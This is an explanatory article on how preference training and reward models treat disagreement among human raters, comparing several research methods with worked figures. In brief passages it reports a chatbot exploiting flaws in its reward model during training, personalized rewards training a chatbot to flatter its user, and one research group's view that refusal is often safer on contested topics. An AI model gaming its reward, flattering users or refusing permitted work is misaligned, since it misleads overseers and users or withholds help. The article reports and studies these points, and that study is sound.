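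The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into training data in five ways and used each version to train seven small language models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model's own probabilities to favour the preferred response over the rejected one, using the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

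| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels available | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority label | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is useful information and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives.

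The training sets weren't equal in size, however. Keeping every rating gave the researchers about three times as many training examples as using one label per item. The unanimous set was smaller still (an estimated 260 items in the table) because raters disagreed on roughly 85% of items. More training examples could produce a larger change regardless of what the raters thought. A fair comparison would cut the full set to 1,761 randomly chosen ratings or repeat the majority labels until the numbers matched.

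Dataset size can't easily explain the result for averaging, though. Averaging also leaves one label per item, but it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. The problem may be using majority voting on a five-point scale with about three raters. If they answer "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", no answer has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The label is then one rater's opinion, which could explain why majority voting did little better than taking a single rater's label. An average would record "neutral", which is at least a fair summary of the three answers.

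If two raters strongly disagree that a response is toxic and one strongly agrees, averaging their ratings gives "disagree" and leaves no trace of the split. The success of averaging suggests that the chatbots benefited from information about degree, and gives little support to the view that they needed the minority's separate votes.

Even in a comparison with equal training sets, lower toxicity wouldn't show that a chatbot represents minorities better. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by one definition of toxicity, and no one asked the outvoted raters whether they preferred the new answers. A minority may also prefer answers that score as more toxic. In Ali and colleagues' data, men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating to the same response, and chatbots trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. A chatbot trained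 only on the strictest tenth of raters might get the best toxicity score even though its training left out the other nine tenths.

The experiment shows that how disagreement is handled can matter more than who the raters are. The gap between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. A developer who recruits a balanced group but gives little thought to the aggregation rule may be neglecting the decision with the larger effect.

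### When raters would accept either response

Pairwise comparisons can also make one response lose even when raters object to neither. Some Malaysians would date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater may accept both answers but can choose only one.

For *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses separately. The 107 prompts drew on topics from local online discussions, such as religion, labour and the use of Malay at work. Language models wrote three responses to each prompt, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority, so picking one winner would discard a response that most raters had accepted.

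Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", a given response would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and at least two of a prompt's three responses would do so about 80% of the time, close to the reported 79%. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and isn't enough by itself to show that they were judging from different cultural perspectives.

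Their written reasons are better evidence of that, though the published examples are only illustrations. For one prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice about office life, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication. Calling the second response wrong would be odd, since no one had to reject it to prefer the first.

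On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so any single winner depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Chua and colleagues report that response A won on 57 prompts and response C on 14, although A had 212 acceptances in total and C had 193. The tie-breaking rule could account for part of A's lead in prompts won.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model would give two equally popular responses about the same score rather than delete every response but the winner, but a small lead in score can have a large effect. Suppose all three raters accept A and two of them also accept B. If each rater must choose one, the rater who accepts only A picks A, and the other two might pick at random. A would then win two thirds of the comparisons, which gives it a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the chatbot would give A 1,024 times as often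 as B, even though two of the three raters accept both.

A developer can avoid this loss by asking raters which responses are acceptable before asking which is best. The developer can then treat a narrow preference between two acceptable responses differently from a dispute in which each side rejects the other's choice. The sample of 20 people is too small to show how often either case arises among Malaysians. Participants were also told to expect disagreement and that there was no single correct answer, which may have made them more willing to accept several responses.

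## Reward models that represent disagreement

Reward models can represent disagreement between raters in several ways. Each design requires different data and gives the chatbot something different to maximize.

| Design | What the developer keeps | What the chatbot's training maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Soft preference labels | Share of raters who preferred each response | One score |
| Mean and variance | Vote shares, ideally with ratings of single responses | Average score, or a cautious low estimate |
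| One reward model per group | Each rater's choices and ID number | Score of the worst-off group |
| Calibrated ensemble | Vote shares | A different score for each of several chatbots |
| Personal rewards | Each user's own choices | That user's predicted score |
| Jury | Each rater's choices, ID and groups | Verdict of a predicted panel |

### Soft preference labels

The smallest change is to train the reward model on the share of raters who preferred each response instead of on the majority's choice. But a Bradley–Terry model can represent a divided vote only by giving the two responses closer scores, so it represents a bitter dispute about hitting a pet in much the same way as indifference between two answers about necklaces.

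Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, confirmed that soft labels shrink the gaps. It is less clear whether they make a better reward model. The paper reports results on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P, in which a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. When trained on MultiPref, models with soft labels scored higher than models with majority labels on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%) but lower on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%). When trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, models with soft labels scored slightly higher on both benchmarks. Each test pair has one correct answer, so none of these figures measures how well a model's scores reflect a split between raters.

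### A mean and a variance for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ. However, the same split of votes between two responses can result from a small difference in mean scores with mild disagreement or a large difference with strong disagreement.

Collecting more votes doesn't fully solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. The multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Votes alone therefore can't show that people disagree more about disciplining pets than about necklaces. With several responses to one prompt, votes can in principle show which response is the most divisive. But two responses produce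 only one vote share, from which the reward model would have to estimate two means and two spreads.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two "anchors", which are yes-or-no judgments of a single response. One asks whether the response clears a low bar, τ₁, and the other whether it clears a higher bar, τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution values that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers, then

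σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

In this invented example, the bars are at −1 and +1.

| Response | Clears the low bar | Clears the high bar | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 84% | 16% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Divisive | 60% | 40% | 3.9 | 0 |

Raters who compared these two responses would split evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model would give both the same score. With the anchors, the developer can see that many more people find the divisive answer either very good or unacceptable.

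The reward model learns from votes and anchors together. These are the accuracies for versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
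| Mean and variance, anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a variance without anchors did little, as the proof would suggest. Anchors raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points on RewardBench, but by about one point or less on PPE-P. On PPE-P, the plain soft-label model was still the best of the models trained on MultiPref.

Part of the gain may come from extra information about quality rather than from representing disagreement. In the theory, an anchor records whether a person considers a response good enough, so differing answers would show that people disagree. In the experiments, DeepSeek or another reward model gave each response a single score, which the researchers compared with two cut-offs to produce the anchors. These labels contain a strong model's assessment of quality, which the competing reward models never received, but no disagreement between people. A fairer test would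 give the Bradley–Terry model the same extra labels.

Fang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot with each reward model and scored its answers with a separate one, UltraRM-13b. The scores stayed up throughout training with the anchored reward models, but with majority labels, or with a variance but no anchors, they soon fell as the chatbot learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. When the researchers instead picked the best of several ready-made responses, ranking them by a low percentile of the predicted scores worked better than using a high one. But UltraRM-13b applies one standard to everybody, so nobody yet knows whether outvoted raters would prefer the resulting answers.

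Human anchors would be easy to collect. Chua and colleagues already asked Malaysian participants whether each response was acceptable, which gives the lower threshold. Also asking whether the response was good would give the higher one.

### One reward model per group

A variance shows that people disagree but not what each side wants. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of raters, and then a single chatbot that tries to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method finds them from the raters' choices:

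1. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Each reward model trains on its own group's choices. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups settle.
4. At every step of chatbot training, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

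The chatbot's objective is therefore

maximize: (lowest average score of any group) − β × KL(trained chatbot, starting chatbot)

In the example of the dying grandmother, the worst-off group gets 3 points from "tell her", 5 from "weigh both sides" and 0 from "say nothing", so the max-min choice is "weigh both sides". Unlike the Borda count's result, this one doesn't depend on whether "say nothing" was among the options.

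Choosing the response that scores highest for the worst-off group requires comparing scores between groups. Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between a group's own scores, so a developer could add 3 to every score of the group that values peace of mind without changing any of its predicted choices. The worst-off group's score would then be 6 for "tell her" and still 5 for "weigh both sides". Somebody has to choose a common zero for the groups, and that choice can change which response is selected.

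The objective also does not depend on how many people are in each group, so the chatbot would weigh both sides even if only 1% of raters put peace of mind first. This protects small minorities. It also protects raters who want members of a religion barred from teaching, if the method gives them a group of their own.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model for everyone. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters, with different instructions for each, and varied the groups' sizes.

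| Majority to minority | Predicted the majority's choices | Predicted the minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. The max-min chatbot did much better for the minority. Across three pairs of groups, GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, preferred the max-min chatbot's answers to the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time. For chatbots trained on a ten-to-one mix with a single reward model, the figure was 45% or 46%. The max-min chatbot did no worse than these chatbots when judged by the majority's preferences.

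But the researchers trained the two groups' reward models on data from equal numbers of simulated raters, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an equal mix. That model scored 52% to 54% for the second group. With only 50 prompts per test, the standard error was about 7 points, so the remaining advantage of separate models could be due to chance. The method also sorted every simulated rater into the right group, but real people who make mistakes and hold mixed views will be harder to sort.

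In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single-reward chatbot wrote long positive reviews, and the max-min chatbot wrote short positive ones. A review can be both short and positive, so the test shows that the method finds a compromise when one exists. But on the comment about religious teachers, a platform must choose one standard or the other. Chakraborty and colleagues call their proof about single reward models an impossibility result, but it measures the distance from a chatbot tailored to one group. When groups want incompatible things, any single chatbot, including theirs, will fall short of a tailored one for someone.

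Max-min training also requires a lot of computation and is prone to instability, according to *MPO* (2025), because the developer has to train several reward models and balance competing objectives. *MPO* proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation.

### Ensembles that match the vote

Many datasets record the vote shares but don't identify the raters. For such data, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an ensemble of weighted reward models. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% of raters prefer A, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher.

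The researchers train the reward models one after another. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the ensemble's remaining error. After each addition, they recalculate all the weights. A developer could then train one chatbot per reward model and either show users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or draw a chatbot at random according to the weights.

Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets with up to eight reward models. They report that ensembles of two to four already matched the votes better than the best possible single reward model, which always favours the majority's choice. That bar is lower than it sounds. If p is the majority's share, the single model counts as predicting 100% for the majority's response, so its squared error is (1 − p)². Now take a useless ensemble that consists of one reward model and its exact opposite, with equal weights.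 It predicts an even split on every pair, with an error of (p − 0.5)². Subtracting gives

(1 − p)² − (p − 0.5)² = 0.75 − p

so the useless ensemble beats the best single model whenever the average majority share is below 75%. It was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. The result for Reddit summaries, where the average was 84%, is more impressive. In the fourth dataset, with an average of 76%, the "raters" were themselves scoring models.

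An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict a 70/30 split. Each member of an ensemble should also represent a coherent point of view, but vote shares can't guarantee that. If 30% of raters dissent on whether contempt is hateful and 30% dissent on whether a joke can be, the vote shares are the same whether or not the same raters dissent on both. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce identical votes, so the ensemble's members need not correspond to any real group.

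They also want to exclude extreme reward models, and they prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of accuracy. They identify outliers by how often a reward model disagrees with raters across all prompts. A reward model that agrees with most people about necklaces, poems and computer code would easily pass this test, even if it gave higher scores to responses that favour a ban on religious teachers.

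To approximate the separate chatbots without training them, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed, though least for the Reddit summaries, so the models in the ensemble had not all learned the same preferences.

### Rewards for individual users

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop looking for a reward that suits everyone. She writes that a reward averaged over raters serves a hypothetical average user who resembles no real person. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, personalized rewards can give both groups what they want without any loss to the majority.

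One design scores a response by adding a universal reward, learned from everyone, to a personal reward, learned from one user's ratings, corrections or conversations. Another puts the user's history or stated preferences into the prompt, so that the chatbot adapts without further training. Storage is no longer a serious obstacle. Gârbacea cites a system that runs thousands of small user-specific add-ons to a language model on a single graphics processor. She also cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks.

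The benefit depends on how accurately the chatbot predicts its user's standard. When users divide 70 to 30, its predictions have to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than always giving the majority's answer. It should therefore give the majority's answer until it has good evidence about the user, which it doesn't have for new users.

Collecting that evidence reduces privacy. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer political views, health, finances and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences about style and content. Users may not realize what their corrections reveal, whereas paid raters know that someone is recording their judgments.

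A personal reward can also lead a chatbot to flatter its user. If a user gives high ratings to answers that agree with him, the chatbot is trained partly to agree, and he may never hear the best objection to his view. Gârbacea discusses the related dangers of filter bubbles, manipulation, and systems so comfortable that people stop revising their values, but argues that aggregation also affects opinion. She cites research in which heavy use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% rise in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

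The most serious risk would be losing a shared minimum standard of safety, since a user could train the chatbot to help harm someone else. Gârbacea therefore proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and technical level can adapt to the user. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of anything that harms third parties stay the same for everyone. Responses on value-laden topics can be personalized, but only with openness, user control and safeguards.

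Personalizing the reward works well for the disagreements about length and format that make up much of the preference data Zhang and colleagues examined. It doesn't settle contested items, such as a request for a leaflet demanding that members of a religion be barred from teaching. The developer still has to decide whether the leaflet harms third parties or expresses a political opinion, and raters disagree about that. Even in a fully personalized system, someone has to write down where the personalization stops.

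### A jury of predicted raters

Jury learning could in principle supply a reward too. The developer would train a model to predict how each rater would score a response, allot the jury's seats, and use the panel's average or median score as the reward. Gordon and colleagues built their version for comment moderation. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which model individual people's ratings, but a benchmark scores a chatbot and doesn't by itself train one. MaxMin-RLHF and the calibrated ensembles share some features with a jury, but the developer doesn't allot seats in either. The experiments on comments, groups and ensembles therefore don't settle whether a jury would improve a reward model.

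Using a jury would change which response wins, but training could still nearly eliminate the response the minority prefers. Suppose seven of twelve predicted jurors accept only response A and five accept only response B. If the reward is the share of jurors who accept a response, A's reward is higher by 2/12, or about 0.17. Starting from equal odds, the chatbot would then give A about 1.2 times as often as B under a strong penalty for departing from its original behavior (β = 1), and 5.3 times as often under a weak one (β = 0.1). If the reward is instead 1 for the jury's choice and 0 for the other response, the weak penalty produces odds of about 22,000 to 1, the same as if the vote had been unanimous.

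The predictions would also be more likely to be wrong in training than in moderation. A moderator applies the jury to comments that people wrote for their own reasons, while training pushes a chatbot toward whatever text scores well, including text unlike anything the raters saw.

### What to do with a divided score

Once a reward model shows that people disagree, the developer still has to decide how the chatbot should answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot gives all the reasonable answers (it is named after the "Overton window", the range of political views the public considers acceptable). A steerable one adopts the perspective a user or developer specifies. A distributional one gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

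For the question about the grandmother, Overton pluralism means presenting both the case for honesty and the case for her peace of mind. This suits advice, because the person asking has to decide and may not have considered both. But it requires a long answer and a rule for what counts as reasonable. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant numbers of people agree with it. They allow developers to add restrictions, such as safety. Without such a restriction, a ban on religious teachers would count as reasonable wherever enough people supported it. They also warn against false balance, where a chatbot presents a weak position as equal to a strong one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

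A steerable chatbot would advise telling the grandmother if the user had said honesty matters most to them. Separate reward models for groups or individuals suit this kind of chatbot best. A steerable chatbot also has to exclude some perspectives, and a broad label such as "Catholic" or "conservative" can produce a stereotype instead of any actual person's view.

A distributional chatbot would advise 60% of users to tell her and give the other 40% the answer that weighs both sides. This is a poor form of pluralism for personal advice, because fewer users would get the answer they prefer than if the chatbot advised everyone to tell her. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, such as when testing a survey, where an opinion that 30% of people hold should appear 30% of the time. Even then, the developer has to specify which population to simulate, and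 harmful opinions will appear in proportion to their support.

Halpern and colleagues' ensembles could serve all three forms, but the researchers doubt that calibration is always appropriate on highly contested issues. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they admit that neutral wording can hide its own bias.

### Matching survey answers

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested how well a language model can learn a population's distribution directly, without a reward model. Using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Jo trained a small Llama model to give each answer a probability equal to its share among respondents. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distributions and the survey results from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

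More than half of that improvement was possible without such training. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance to 0.17. The trained model still did better than that on new questions, and training on one topic usually helped with others. For example, training on answers about politics improved predictions about trust in institutions.

The side effects were harder to predict. Training on the surveys lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on answers from the game show *Family Feud* raised that score but made the model worse at creative writing. The model cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines.

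Jo also found that the survey training made no noticeable difference to the models' answers to open questions, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. A chatbot can therefore match a population's survey answers while its ordinary conversation stays the same. Jo tested only one small model, with eight open questions, and judged the replies by reading them. Larger models may be better at carrying the survey distribution over to open answers.

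### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most of OpenAI's recent publications on disagreement relate to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest model spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide and compares their views with the Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document. OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements and released the data.

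In a related study described on its alignment blog, OpenAI asked participants to rank several responses and then rate six possible criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Participants could also add their own criteria. The ratings record why someone prefers a response and how much they care, which a pairwise choice leaves out. For example, a student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant could rate mentioning it a 10, while a richer user who finds it tedious could rate it a −1. The ratings still aren't strictly comparable between people.

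OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed rules on style, reasoning that style should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This resembles Gârbacea's division between style and values, and it directly prohibits flattery. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

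These disclosures are about a written policy and the public's opinion of it. OpenAI can change a rule in the Model Spec in response to a survey without revealing how it combines conflicting ratings when it trains a reward model. The InstructGPT paper and Bai and colleagues' paper from Anthropic reported how often raters agreed, but both date from 2022. To check how a current reward model treats minority views, an outsider would need the individual ratings, or at least the model's accuracy for raters who often dissent.

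### The case for one written policy

A developer could reject all these designs and train the chatbot to follow one public policy, keeping dissenting ratings only for audit. The argument from consistency applies here as it does to moderation, but a single public policy is also easier to scrutinize. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and as a public reference point that people can criticize. They can't criticize the weights of an eight-member ensemble in the same way. Regulators also can't easily establish what a chatbot does if it behaves differently for every user, as Gârbacea's opponents object.

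A single policy can present several opinions. For example, the written rule "On contested moral questions, set out the main positions and don't recommend one" produces Overton pluralism. Raters can then check whether an answer followed the rule, which is much less divisive than asking whether they agree with the answer.

Whoever writes the policy would still be choosing whose standard to follow on many items, and could use the dissenting ratings to see which raters are left dissatisfied. Suppose 20% of prompts are contested, the policy follows standard A, and 30% of raters hold standard B. Ignoring slips, the chatbot's answers satisfy raters 94% of the time on average, but they satisfy A's supporters 100% of the time and B's supporters only 80%. An auditor could find this difference by grouping raters as MaxMin-RLHF does and reporting each group's result, without training the model to prioritize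 the worst-off group.

Such an audit is useful only if someone can act on it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is a matter of governance, because a system can only be aligned enough, for particular people and with particular trade-offs. In his view, institutions have to manage those trade-offs continually and give affected communities a way to contest or reshape the decisions. A company could meet OpenAI's description of a public reference point by publishing its policy, while letting only its own staff read the recorded dissent. B's supporters would then have no way to learn how often they lose.
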